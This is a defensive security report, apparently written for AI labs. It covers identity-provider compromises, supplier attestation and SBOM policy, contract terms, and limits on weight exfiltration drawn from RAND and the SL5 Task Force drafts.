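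If credentials are short-lived, a thief can do less with any that the malware finds. PyPI recommends Trusted Publishers, which gives the release process a new token each time instead of storing a permanent one. This would have prevented the theft of permanent PyPI passwords that led to the March release. It could not stop TanStack's attacker, who was already inside the release process when it created the token. If the master key that LiteLLM leaked in May had expired after a week, it would have stopped working four months before the attacker tried it.

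## Depending on an identity provider

Control of an identity provider such as Okta does more damage than a leaked key to one system, like LiteLLM's, because the provider's tokens give access to an organisation's email, code repositories and cloud accounts. An attacker who can forge or steal those tokens can read a lab's files without putting any malware on the lab's computers.

### How single sign-on works

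Single sign-on lets an employee log in once and then use many services. Suppose an engineer opens the lab's code repository in the morning.

1. The repository sends her browser to the identity provider instead of asking for a password.
2. The provider checks her password and a second factor, such as a hardware key.
3. The provider creates a token, a short message containing her identity, the service she wants and an expiry time, and signs it with a private key.
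4. Her browser passes the token to the repository, which checks the signature with the provider's public key. The provider publishes its public keys at a fixed web address, where any service can fetch them.
5. The repository checks the other details, such as the expiry time, and lets her in.

When she opens her email an hour later, the provider recognises her browser and issues another token without asking for the password again.

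The repository never receives the password or the hardware key. It relies on the token's signature, so anyone with the private key can create a valid token for any employee. Multi-factor authentication doesn't stop a forger, because the forger skips the sign-in step where it happens.

The provider's administrators can get into other people's accounts without the signing key, by resetting passwords and registering new phones, so attackers target them too. Microsoft (2026) describes a group that tricked IT staff and senior managers at one organisation into approving fraudulent login prompts. The group then registered its own device as the victims' second factor, which locked them out.

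Outside apps usually get access through a related system called OAuth. An employee or administrator approves an app, such as a backup program, and the app then receives its own tokens for the data it needs. The tokens work without anyone logging in again, so anyone who steals them needs neither a password nor a second factor.

### Forged tokens: the SVR and Storm-0558

In the SolarWinds operation, the SVR entered its victims' networks and then forged tokens in SAML, an older format, to reach some victims' cloud services. These victims ran AD FS, Microsoft software that lets an organisation act as its own identity provider. According to MITRE, the intruders stole the key that encrypted the AD FS signing certificates, decrypted the certificates and used them to impersonate users.

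The SVR also used administrator rights to add a certificate of its own to those a victim's cloud accepted. A victim who replaced the stolen certificate but overlooked the added one would still have been open to forged tokens, even after resetting every password.

In the Storm-0558 case, the key belonged to Microsoft itself. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and outside experts, found in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intruders read email at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Other victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China.

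Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. But it replaced keys of this type by hand, and it stopped replacing them in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail. Microsoft had started publishing its consumer and business keys at the same address without properly updating the software that told them apart. The business email service therefore verified the signature but didn't check whether the key was allowed to sign for business customers. As a result, the intruders could open almost any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

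Nobody has publicly established how the attackers got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses and announced in September 2023 that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when it fails. By November it had told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct its public account until March 2024. Customers who believed the first account would have thought Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw.

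The panel concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It based this partly on a comparison with other cloud companies, which had controls that Microsoft lacked. Those companies described their own controls to the panel and may have overstated them, but the unretired key and the faulty check are strong enough evidence without the comparison.

The attribution to China is strong. Microsoft and US investigators agree on it, and Google linked the 2009 attack on its systems to at least one entity tied to the group. However, the review leaves many of its sources unnamed, so outsiders can't check all of the evidence.

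### Stolen tokens and app credentials

Attackers more often steal tokens or app credentials than signing keys. In autumn 2023 an intruder got into Okta's customer support system. Customers had uploaded recordings of browser sessions to help Okta diagnose faults, and some recordings contained working session tokens. Okta said the intruder had taken files belonging to 134 customers and used the tokens to hijack sessions at five of them. No one has publicly attributed this breach to a state.

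Cloudflare, one of the five, replaced many of its exposed credentials but missed four. In November 2023, an intruder used those four to reach Cloudflare's internal wiki and some of its source code. Cloudflare believed the intruder worked for a state but did not name one.

The Salesloft thefts of August 2025 affected far more organisations. Salesloft's Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams, held OAuth tokens for its customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores companies' customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers used stolen tokens to export large amounts of data between 8 and 18 August. They then searched the data for Amazon cloud keys, passwords and other credentials. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that the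 thefts may have affected more than 700 organisations.

SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) attributes the Drift thefts to the criminal group ShinyHunters, while Larsen and colleagues use only their own label, UNC6395. SC Media also links ShinyHunters to a similar attack on Klue, a company that collects information about its customers' competitors. The security company Huntress was among the organisations that lost data through Klue, according to Channel Insider's *Klue Breach Exposes Salesforce Data Through OAuth Token Theft* (2026).

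The Hacker News' *Hackers Use Compromised ConnectWise Credential to Sign In to 173 Microsoft 365* (2026) reports that unknown attackers used a single credential to enter the Microsoft 365 systems of 173 organisations. The credential belonged to a ConnectWise backup app that had permission to read customers' email, files and Teams data. The attackers moved from one organisation to the next within seconds, apparently with a script. Huntress, which was investigating the case in October 2026, also found that in at least one organisation another ConnectWise app had made itself a global administrator and added new passwords to two trusted apps, one of them Huntress's own.

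States also use this route. Microsoft (2025) warned in March that Silk Typhoon, a Chinese state espionage group, was targeting IT suppliers. Since late 2024 the group had used keys stolen from suppliers, including companies that manage privileged logins, to enter their customers' systems. Most of the known victims were in state and local government or the IT industry.

Once inside, Silk Typhoon sometimes added its own password to an app that the victim had already approved, then used the app to collect email. The app's name and permissions stayed the same, so an administrator who reviewed only the list of approved apps would not have noticed the added password.

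### How far one provider's mistake could reach

In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider for businesses. His *One Token to rule them all* (2025) explains that an old Microsoft interface failed to check which customer a certain kind of internal token belonged to. An attacker could have used a token from their own test account to act as an administrator at almost any other Entra ID customer. No security setting could have protected a customer, and an intruder who only read the directory would have left no record in the customer's logs. The flaw's official entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), gives it the maximum severity score of 10.

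Microsoft fixed the flaw worldwide three days after Mollema reported it. It found no sign in its internal records that anyone had abused the flaw, but customers could not check this for themselves. The case shows the danger of a shared provider but also one advantage, since thousands of organisations running their own copies of faulty software would have taken far longer to install a fix.

### Should a lab run its own identity system?

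A large provider has specialists who watch for attacks on all its customers. Once Microsoft understood the Storm-0558 operation, it could cancel the key and search for other victims, most of whom would never have found the intrusion on their own. A lab's own system would attract less attention from attackers and not depend on a key that also opens millions of other accounts. But the SVR stole the SAML certificates it used from organisations that ran their own systems, so self-hosting alone does not protect a lab.

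A lab should probably use a large provider for office work. A separate system makes more sense for the network that stores the weights, because few people need access to that network and they use few applications there.

A second account with the same provider would cost less, but it would have been just as vulnerable to Storm-0558 and the Entra ID flaw. Protection depends on having a separate signing key. Microsoft's national clouds, which it runs separately for some governments, sign tokens with their own keys, so Mollema thinks an attacker probably could not have reached them from the public cloud, though he could not test this.

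The separate system also works best as a second login alongside the provider's. Suppose the large provider has a 1% chance each year of a compromise that reaches the lab, and the lab's own system has a 3% chance because a smaller team runs it. Replacing the provider with the lab's system would triple the risk. Requiring staff to log in through both would reduce the risk to 0.03%, as long as the failures are independent.

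The cost is a minor obstacle. Keeping one engineer on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes about five people, if each works 35 hours after leave and training. At an assumed $500,000 each, they cost $2.5 million a year, which is small for a company that spends billions on chips. Lockouts may be more annoying. If two login systems each work 99.9% of the time, staff who need both will be locked out for about 17 hours a year, instead of 9 with one system.

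Mistakes are the more serious drawback. A small team may forget to close a former employee's account, let a certificate expire or fall behind on security updates. It may also reconnect the two systems for convenience. Silk Typhoon has targeted the servers that synchronise an organisation's own accounts with its cloud accounts, because controlling such a server can give access to both. A lab would create a similar weakness if it automatically copied account changes from the office system to the weights network, or let staff reset their weights network passwords through office email.

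### Checks on the provider and its connections

A lab should ask its provider where it keeps its signing keys, how often it replaces them and how many customers each key covers. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends storing keys in isolated systems, using dedicated hardware where feasible, and replacing them automatically, for example every month. A thief would then have to steal a new key each month. The Board also recommends separate keys for each customer, which Oracle's cloud already requires for signing requests. Ordinary key-storage hardware may not handle the largest providers' traffic, but it can easily handle that of a lab's own system.

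Another safeguard is to bind tokens to devices. Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. *Microsoft 365 Token-Replay Attacks Compromise 97 Accounts at 79 Organizations* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that attackers reused stolen tokens and also registered 48 devices of their own. A bound token works only if the device presenting it proves with a private key that it is the device that received the token. Binding would therefore have made the tokens in Okta's support files useless on any other device. It would not have stopped Storm-0558, because someone who can sign tokens can bind them to their own device.

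The lab also needs logs it can read itself. The State Department discovered the Storm-0558 intrusion because it paid extra for a log of mailbox access and had written its own rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual access. The Commerce Department did not have that log. Microsoft switched it on after the intrusion but could not supply earlier records, so Commerce was unable to assess the damage fully.

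To find forged tokens, a lab can compare the logins each service records with the tokens the provider reports issuing. It should immediately investigate any login with no matching token. It should also set alerts for new signing certificates, new administrators and new passwords on existing apps, since the SVR or Silk Typhoon has made each of these kinds of change.

The inventory of connected apps should list each app's permissions, who approved them and when the app last used them. The lab can then remove unused apps and limit the rest, for example to particular mailboxes. Employees should not be able to approve new apps on their own. The Hacker News' *Suspected Russian Hackers Abuse Google OAuth and WhatsApp Linking to Hijack Accounts* (2026) describes three suspected Russian espionage groups that abused legitimate login procedures to take over personal accounts. A lab can't control its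 employees' personal accounts, but it can keep work data out of them. The lab should also remove tokens and passwords from any file it sends to a supplier's support staff.

Finally, the lab needs a tested way to cut the link to a provider or app. In the ConnectWise case, ending users' sessions didn't stop the attackers, because they were logging in as the app. Disabling the app stopped it from getting new tokens, but existing ones could work for up to 90 minutes. The servers that hold weights should therefore be able to reject a provider's tokens and end all open sessions immediately, without waiting for the provider.

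Staff then need another way to log in. The lab can keep a few emergency accounts that don't depend on the provider, with passwords stored offline and an alarm that sounds whenever someone uses one. These accounts bypass the normal checks, so opening one should require two people. The lab should rehearse the whole procedure at least once a year, because the rehearsal may reveal a service that nobody listed and that stops working when the link goes down.

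## Setting requirements for suppliers: US policy after SolarWinds

A lab can make many of these checks only if its suppliers cooperate, so it needs to write its requirements into contracts. After the SolarWinds compromise, the US government tried to set common requirements for all its software suppliers. It dropped them in January 2026, but the documents it wrote for them are still a useful starting point for a lab's own contracts.

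### From Executive Order 14028 to a signed form

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021, five months after FireEye exposed the SolarWinds compromise. Akin Gump's *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Overhaul Software Supply Chain* calls the order a direct response to SolarWinds and similar incidents. The order (Federal Register, 2021) directed the standards agency NIST to write guidance on secure software development, including separate build environments, multi-factor authentication and records of where code came from. Suppliers would also give buyers a software bill of materials (SBOM) and sign a self-attestation, a statement that they followed the required practices. They would have to vouch for the integrity and origin of open-source components only "to the extent practicable".

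NIST published version 1.1 of its Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) in February 2022 and added a companion for AI models in July 2024. In September 2022, the White House budget office, OMB, made the framework binding through memorandum M-22-18, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain*. Agencies could use covered software only if its producer could attest to following NIST's guidance, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Announces Requirements for Ensuring the Integrity of Software* (2022). Crowell & Moring's *Going Hard on Software* adds that agencies had 270 days to collect attestations for critical software and a year for the rest. Suppliers could submit an approved assessor's report instead of an attestation.

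In June 2023, a second memorandum, M-23-16 (OMB's *Update to Memorandum M-22-18*, 2023), clarified that the maker of the finished product had to sign the attestation, not the maintainers of libraries inside it. The government did not release the final form until March 2024, 18 months after the first memorandum (CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form*, 2024).

The draft form, reproduced in Chainguard's *CISA Secure Software Development Attestation Form (Draft)*, asked suppliers to separate and protect each build environment and to monitor access to it. Other requirements were looser, and a supplier with large gaps in its practices could honestly agree to them. The final wording, quoted in Tidelift's *Final CISA Secure Software Development Attestation Form released*, required a "good-faith effort" to maintain trusted sources of code, and records of components' origins "to the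 greatest extent feasible".

### What the withdrawal left in place

The attestation form relied on the supplier's word. In January 2025, President Biden tried to change this with Executive Order 14144, *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025). Suppliers would have had to send evidence for their attestations to the cybersecurity agency CISA, which would have checked a sample. The government would have published the results and could have referred failures to the attorney general. The order also acknowledged that secure development practices are "not sufficient" against determined state attackers.

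President Trump removed these checks less than five months later, in Executive Order 14306 (the Federal Register's *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity*, 2025). The Congressional Research Service, in *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025), interprets the order as moving responsibility from the federal government to industry, or removing it altogether. The order kept a planned update of NIST's framework, and Booth, Ogata and colleagues published a draft, *SSDF Version 1.2*, in December 2025. A lab should check whether NIST has finalised the draft before citing it in a contract.

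On 23 January 2026 OMB withdrew both memoranda with a third, M-26-05 (*Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*). Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and write their own policies for checking both. They may keep using the 2024 form and may require suppliers to provide an SBOM on request. If the supplier runs a cloud platform, the SBOM should describe the system serving customers. Executive Order 14028 itself remained in place, according to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington.

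### What an SBOM entry is good for

In July 2026, CISA, the NSA, the FBI and agencies from 13 other countries published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which lists what an SBOM should contain. It replaces a list from 2021 and has 17 fields. Nine describe the SBOM itself, such as who wrote it and when, and eight describe each component. An entry for the compression library in the xz case might contain the following (the hash is invented and shortened).

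| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | liblzma5 |
| Producer | The Tukaani Project |
| Version | 5.6.1 |
| Identifier | pkg:deb/debian/liblzma5@5.6.1-1 |
| Hash and algorithm | 7c41…e09b, SHA-256 |
| Licence | 0BSD |
| Dependency | Needed by libsystemd0 |

An SBOM is mainly useful for finding a component after somebody reports a problem with it. Suppose a lab has 400 products and complete SBOMs for 300 of them. On the day Freund exposed the xz backdoor, the lab could have searched those 300 for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 within minutes. It would have had to investigate the other 100 itself or write to their suppliers and wait. A supplier can also issue a notice explaining whether a flaw in a listed component affects its product, which saves the lab from investigating harmless matches.

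Searching a software bill of materials (SBOM) for a compromised component works only if the SBOM is complete. The 2021 rules required only direct dependencies, so an SBOM for the login program sshd could have listed systemd's library but omitted liblzma, which that library depends on. The 2026 version also covers indirect dependencies, and suppliers have to state whether missing information is unknown or withheld. A signature on the SBOM shows who wrote it, but not whether the author left anything out. CISA suggests using tools that analyse the finished program to find unlisted components.

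### Testing the tools against three attacks

The table shows what each tool could have revealed to a customer who used it well.

| Case | SBOM | Self-attestation | Build provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Nothing suspicious | Weak access controls, if the supplier answered honestly | Nothing suspicious |
| xz Utils | An unnecessary library in the login service; later, where the bad versions were | Nothing | A release archive with no record linking it to the public repository |
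| 3CX | Altered libraries, if someone compared hashes with the originals | Weak login rules, if the supplier answered honestly | Libraries with no valid record from their original makers |

A software bill of materials (SBOM) would not have revealed the SolarWinds compromise, because the backdoor was in Orion's own code. The SBOM would have listed the same components as for a clean version, and the hash would have matched the infected file. A provenance record would not have revealed the compromise either, because it would have accurately described an infected build.

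SolarWinds' Security Statement, over which the SEC sued the company, was close to a self-attestation, and it reassured customers. If the SEC's allegations were true, an honest statement would instead have warned them about conditions that help intruders, though not about the intruders themselves.

Self-attestation would have been even less useful for xz. Collin had no duty to sign an attestation, and a company that shipped his library could truthfully have claimed a good-faith effort to check it. If an agency had asked the project for an attestation in 2024, Jia Tan might have signed it.

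Provenance records could have helped in the xz case, because Jia Tan made the release archives himself. A customer who accepted only archives built by an automated service from the public repository would have rejected his. But few open-source projects offered such records in 2024, so that customer would also have had to reject most other packages.

The 3CX compromise is the best example of how an SBOM could help. In the Windows app, the attackers hid their code in two library files, one from the open-source FFmpeg project and one from Microsoft. A customer could have hashed each installed file and used an SBOM to identify the original to compare it with. The Microsoft file should have matched exactly, but a mismatch in the FFmpeg file would have been weaker evidence of tampering because suppliers often compile their own copies. An SBOM would not have mentioned X_TRADER, which was never part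 of the app.

### Was OMB right to withdraw the requirement?

OMB's director, Russell Vought, called the attestation process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also said it kept agencies from tailoring requirements to their own risks and did not address insecure hardware.

The three cases give him some support, since a signed form would not have exposed any of the backdoors. The point about hardware is only partly right. The form could not have revealed a chip added to a circuit board, but M-22-18 defined software to include firmware, according to Inside Government Contracts. M-26-05 refers agencies to a CISA framework for listing hardware components but does not require them to use it.

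SAFECode, a software-industry group that promotes secure development, disputes that the process was a burden. Its main complaint had been that the form covered only some of NIST's framework. It argues that suppliers only had to state that they followed the practices, not write a document proving it, and that a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly have met the standard already. This is convincing for large companies, but a small supplier without such a programme would have had much more to do.

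SAFECode's other, stronger argument is that the whole government accepted one form, which agencies with few software experts could rely on. If 20 agencies now write their own questionnaires, suppliers will spend more time on paperwork than before. SAFECode therefore urges agencies to keep using NIST's framework when they ask for attestations. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* likewise warns contractors that they will have to follow each agency's rules separately.

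The process was unproven partly because the government cancelled the planned checks before they produced any results. Neither OMB nor SAFECode says how much attestation cost or how many suppliers signed. CISA reports that more organisations are using SBOMs but gives no figure.

A signed statement also has legal value that OMB's memorandum does not discuss, because the False Claims Act lets the US government recover money from contractors who lie to it. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* describes a steady series of settlements in 2025 with defence contractors that had accepted cybersecurity terms without meeting them. Keeping one short form and checking a sample of the answers would probably have been better than either the old process or its withdrawal.

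### Rules and guidance for AI

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), an intelligence and cybersecurity agency, revised its guidance on AI supply chains in March 2026 with the NSA and agencies from six other countries. The guidance, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, recommends that organisations require software bills of materials (SBOMs) and similar lists for AI models, accept only signed drivers and firmware, and make suppliers report incidents as soon as they discover them. Labs can ignore this advice, but their customers may start making the same demands.

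The guidance also covers some AI model file formats that can contain code which runs when someone loads the model, a danger that ordinary software rules may not cover. Researchers found in 2025 that malicious files in such formats were still getting past the checks on popular sharing sites. A lab that downloads other developers' models for comparison should use formats that hold only weights and open the files on an isolated machine.

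In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) proposed a list of what an SBOM for an AI system should contain. Its seven groups of entries include models, datasets and infrastructure. For each model, the list includes a hash of the weights and a description of any earlier model the developer started from. The list is not mandatory and adds to the ordinary SBOM instead of replacing it, as Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) points out.

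A lab could use the hash to check that a cloud company is running the weights the lab supplied. But a stolen copy has the same hash as the original, so the list does nothing against theft. The hash also wouldn't reveal poisoned training data if the poisoning happened before the developer calculated the hash.

Section 1513 of the US defence act for 2026 could have more force. It orders the Pentagon to write security rules for the AI it acquires and to impose them on contractors (AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The rules must cover model weights, counterfeit parts and poisoned data. The strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, must give protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's term for its classified and military networks.

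According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), the rules will become part of the Pentagon's existing certification scheme for contractors. They will not directly protect a model that a lab never sells to the Pentagon. The act also directs the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development, and it sets no deadline for finishing the rules.

Since 11 September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting in their products. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send a warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report on an incident is due within a month, and one on a flaw is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. A lab that sells a desktop app in Europe probably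 counts as a manufacturer.

The deadline starts only when the supplier becomes aware of the problem, so it would not have helped during the months when nobody at SolarWinds knew about the backdoor. It could also do little about a supplier that dismisses warnings, as 3CX did at first.

ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) notes that open-source "stewards", which are organisations such as foundations, must also report to the extent that they are involved in development. A lone volunteer like Collin would therefore not count. The reports go to public authorities, whose collection of unfixed flaws would be valuable to a spy. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Commission has set conditions under which authorities can delay passing a report on.

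The rest of the law applies from December 2027 (Ireland's NCSC's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026), when manufacturers will also have to include an SBOM in their technical files. Many manufacturers are not ready. *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026), by the security vendor Greenbone, cites a survey in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the law.

### Excluding a supplier

Governments can also ban a supplier. The US defence act for the 2019 fiscal year barred the government from buying certain telecommunications equipment, mainly Huawei's. According to Freshfields, the 2026 defence act bars contractors from using AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek or its parent High Flyer in work for defence or intelligence agencies. The ban also covers AI companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and any company in which High Flyer indirectly owns 20%.

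A ban is easier to enforce than a security standard because it depends on who made the product rather than how well they made it. For the same reason, a ban would not have prevented the SolarWinds compromise, in which the SVR broke into an American company.

The Pentagon has also designated an American AI lab, Anthropic, a supply-chain risk. It did so after the company sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September 2026. Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A California court had found a parallel designation under another law unconstitutional.

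### What to put in a contract

A lab can refuse to buy a product but cannot ban it from the market. How much it can demand of a supplier depends mainly on its share of that supplier's revenue. The division below is a judgement, and a small supplier may agree to terms that a large one would refuse.

| Subject | Most labs can demand | Usually only a large buyer can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Components | An SBOM with hashes for every release | An independent rebuild of closed-source software |
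| Build system | Written answers to specific questions | Inspection of the build servers |
| Incidents | Notice within 24 hours | The supplier's logs and access to its investigators |
| Updates | Signed updates that the lab can delay | A version without remote access |
| Control | Notice of new owners, subcontractors and development sites | A veto over who works on the lab's product |
| Data | No training on the lab's data | Separate storage and encryption keys |
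| Continuity | Notice before support ends | Source code held by a third party in case the supplier fails |

The incident clause should cover intrusions into the supplier's source code, build servers, signing keys and support systems, even if the supplier has no evidence of harm to customers. Juniper noticed intruders in 2012 and 2014 without realising they had tampered with its product, so a clause limited to confirmed harm to customers would not have required a warning. The contract should also require the supplier to keep its logs for at least a year.

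A lab should ask suppliers specific questions about their build systems, because the SolarWinds ruling gave precise promises more legal weight than vague ones. The 2024 attestation form is a good source of topics, but the lab should replace phrases such as "good-faith effort" with specific requirements.

Compensation is much less valuable to a lab than information, so a lab with limited bargaining power should give up a higher damages limit before it gives up early notice of a compromise or the right to delay updates. Suppose a contract limits damages to one year's fees of $200,000, and the supplier's failure leads to the theft of a model that cost $500 million to train. The payment would cover 0.04% of the training cost, and the thief would still have the weights.

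Even the largest labs have little leverage over a supplier they can't replace, such as Nvidia. They may do better by asking jointly for the same SBOM format, firmware hashes or outside audit, since the supplier could then do the work once for all of them. Their lawyers should check that such cooperation complies with competition law.

None of these terms binds a volunteer who gives code away. A lab can pay a company to support an open-source package and put the terms in that company's contract. Otherwise the lab itself has to create the SBOM, check the provenance and watch for a change of maintainer.

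## Limiting what a compromised component can reach

Even a lab that checks its suppliers carefully should expect attackers to compromise one of them. Suppose its servers depend on 600 products, and attackers have a 1 in 1,000 chance of compromising each one every year. The chance that they compromise at least one in a year is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45%, and over five years it rises to 95%. These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones lead to the same conclusion. The lab therefore needs a network in which a tampered product can't easily steal the weights.

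### What a tampered component still has to do

Getting malware into a lab's software is only the start of a theft. The attacker still has to complete four steps.

1. Run near the weights. The malicious code has to reach a machine that stores or loads the weights, or one that can send commands to such a machine. The lab can make this harder by keeping few products on those machines and blocking any program that isn't on an approved list.
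2. Read them. Code on the right server may still lack the decryption key or the necessary permissions.
3. Gather them. A large model is usually spread over many chips, so an implant on one machine may see only part of it. The attacker has to collect the parts or find a complete checkpoint. Either way, he has to copy terabytes of data, which may set off an alarm.
4. Send them out. The copy needs a route to the outside, unless somebody carries it out on a drive.

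The lab can prevent the theft by blocking any one of these steps. But installing some products completes the first two steps. A GPU driver, for example, runs on the same machine as the weights and can read them, so a lab with a tampered driver has to stop the theft at the third or fourth step. Some SolarWinds customers were protected this way because they ran the infected program on servers with no internet access.

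Sabotage takes fewer steps than theft. An attacker who wants to damage a model or hide a backdoor in it has to reach the weights and change them, but doesn't have to send anything out.

The reading step is the hardest to restrict, because researchers need the weights too. RAND (2024) recommends that even authorised staff use one of three restricted forms of access. They can call a small set of functions that the security team has reviewed, run any code they like on a server with a strict limit on its output, or work freely in a room with no network and no electronic devices. The functions need careful review, because a program can repeatedly call one that returns a single weight until it has the whole model. RAND notes that much popular software for debugging models and studying how they work needs full access to the weights, so it fits none of the three. If an attacker tampered with such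 software, it could read all the weights.

### What RAND asks of suppliers

RAND defines five security levels, each for a stronger attacker. Every level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main demands on suppliers | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A good reputation | Not specified |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | A review by the lab's security team | Not specified |
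| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | An inventory of all installed software; security to match the lab's own | 2 |
| 4 | Leading state hackers in their routine operations | An allowlist of approved programs; SLSA Level 3 for all software; source-code audits for hardware | 4 |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Only products that the lab or an extremely reliable source has developed or vetted | 8 |

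At level 3, the lab blocks software it can't track. It also requires any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the lab itself. RAND expects a level 3 lab to have at least two dozen security staff, so a ten-person software company could hardly comply. The lab would have to keep that company's product away from anything sensitive.

Level 4 would exclude much of what labs run today. RAND thinks popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review because they have so many dependencies, so a lab would have to work hard to secure them or write its own. RAND also says the gaps in hardware auditing are particularly large for network cards and GPUs, and these are among the components closest to the weights. It calls SLSA "far from a guarantee". The malicious TanStack packages carried valid SLSA Level 3 provenance, so they would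 have met that part of the requirement.

Almost nothing in a typical lab's inventory would qualify at level 5, and RAND concluded in 2024 that no organisation could yet achieve that level. RAND suggests that the national security community could recommend trusted suppliers. That might satisfy an American lab, but foreign customers may want other evidence because the NSA, which designed Dual_EC, is part of that community.

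The last column of the table is just as important for supply-chain attacks. RAND counts a layer as independent only if it should hold even when all the others have failed. Layers that share a component can fail together, so a lab should list each layer's suppliers before counting the layers.

### How long a model takes to leave

Limiting outbound data can slow a theft that every other defence has missed. A 2-terabyte model is 16 trillion bits, so sending it out at 10 gigabits per second takes 1,600 seconds. The table also shows a compressed copy of 500 gigabytes, which a thief could make by rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4. RAND notes that such copies still perform decently.

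| Outbound limit | Full model | Compressed copy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |
| 25 kilobits per second | 20 years | 5 years |

Limiting a connection to 1 megabit per second gives the lab weeks or months to notice the theft of a model, which could be over before anyone had read an alert at 10 gigabits per second. The model may also be outdated by the time the thief has all of it. The limit works even if nobody detects the intruder, as long as the intruder can't raise it. RAND therefore wants hardware to enforce it, such as a cable that can't carry data any faster.

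The last row corresponds to RAND's suggestion for level 4 that all outbound connections together carry no more than about 5% of the size of the weights per year. For this model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or roughly half the speed of a dial-up modem.

These times may be too optimistic. Many large models consist of specialised parts, only some of which run at once, and RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities. It advises labs to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of the size of the whole. On that assumption, a thief could copy the useful part in only 18.5 days at 1 megabit per second.

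The limit also has to apply to all exits combined. If five sites each hold a copy and can each send 1 megabit per second, a thief can take a fifth of the model from each and finish in 37 days. A lab that gives researchers individual allowances would need a separate limit on the total. RAND suggests that a lab could let up to 50 researchers each take out 1 gigabyte a month, but together they could take 600 gigabytes a year, or 30% of this model.

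An attacker can still send out small secrets quickly. A 1-megabyte document describing a training method takes 8 seconds at 1 megabit per second and about five minutes at 25 kilobits per second. An encryption key is even smaller, and a thief who has one may be able to read a stolen backup. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that knowledge of training methods can also leak through conversations and visible screens, which network limits don't affect. A rival can also train its own model on the answers that a lab's model gives to customers, without taking any weights.

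A limit on outgoing bandwidth also restricts how many users a model can serve. If a token takes up about 5 bytes, 1 megabit per second carries 25,000 tokens, enough for 500 people who each receive 50 tokens per second. A service with millions of users needs far more, so a strict limit is much easier to apply to training and internal research than to a public service. For public services, RAND proposes a tamper-proof device that could run the model but never output its weights, though in 2024 it knew of no working example.

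### The SL5 Task Force's draft

The most detailed public plan for level 5 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants labs to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published as a first draft in March 2026, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. Security leaders from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, but they don't necessarily endorse all of it. The plan assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

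The lab would build an internal network with no connection to the outside world. The machines that load the weights would sit inside it in "weight enclaves", smaller networks with stricter rules. Researchers would do most of their work outside the enclaves and send requests into them.

An enclave would run only code that the lab had tested and signed, and nobody could write or edit programs there interactively. So a tampered update from a supplier could not install itself. But if the lab's tests missed a backdoor in the update, the lab would sign it, just as SolarWinds signed its infected releases.

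Hardware would limit how fast data could leave each enclave. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify a rate, because the right limit depends on the model's size. They assume that the model is much larger than the results researchers need to take out, and acknowledge that a lab would need other controls if it weren't. A lab could save bandwidth by deleting a model's intermediate reasoning and sending out only the answer. It could also send out a brief plan for an experiment and have a less capable model outside the enclave carry it out.

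Each enclave would have to fit inside one facility, with no direct network link to any other enclave. Staff would use encrypted drives to move anything too large for the outbound limit.

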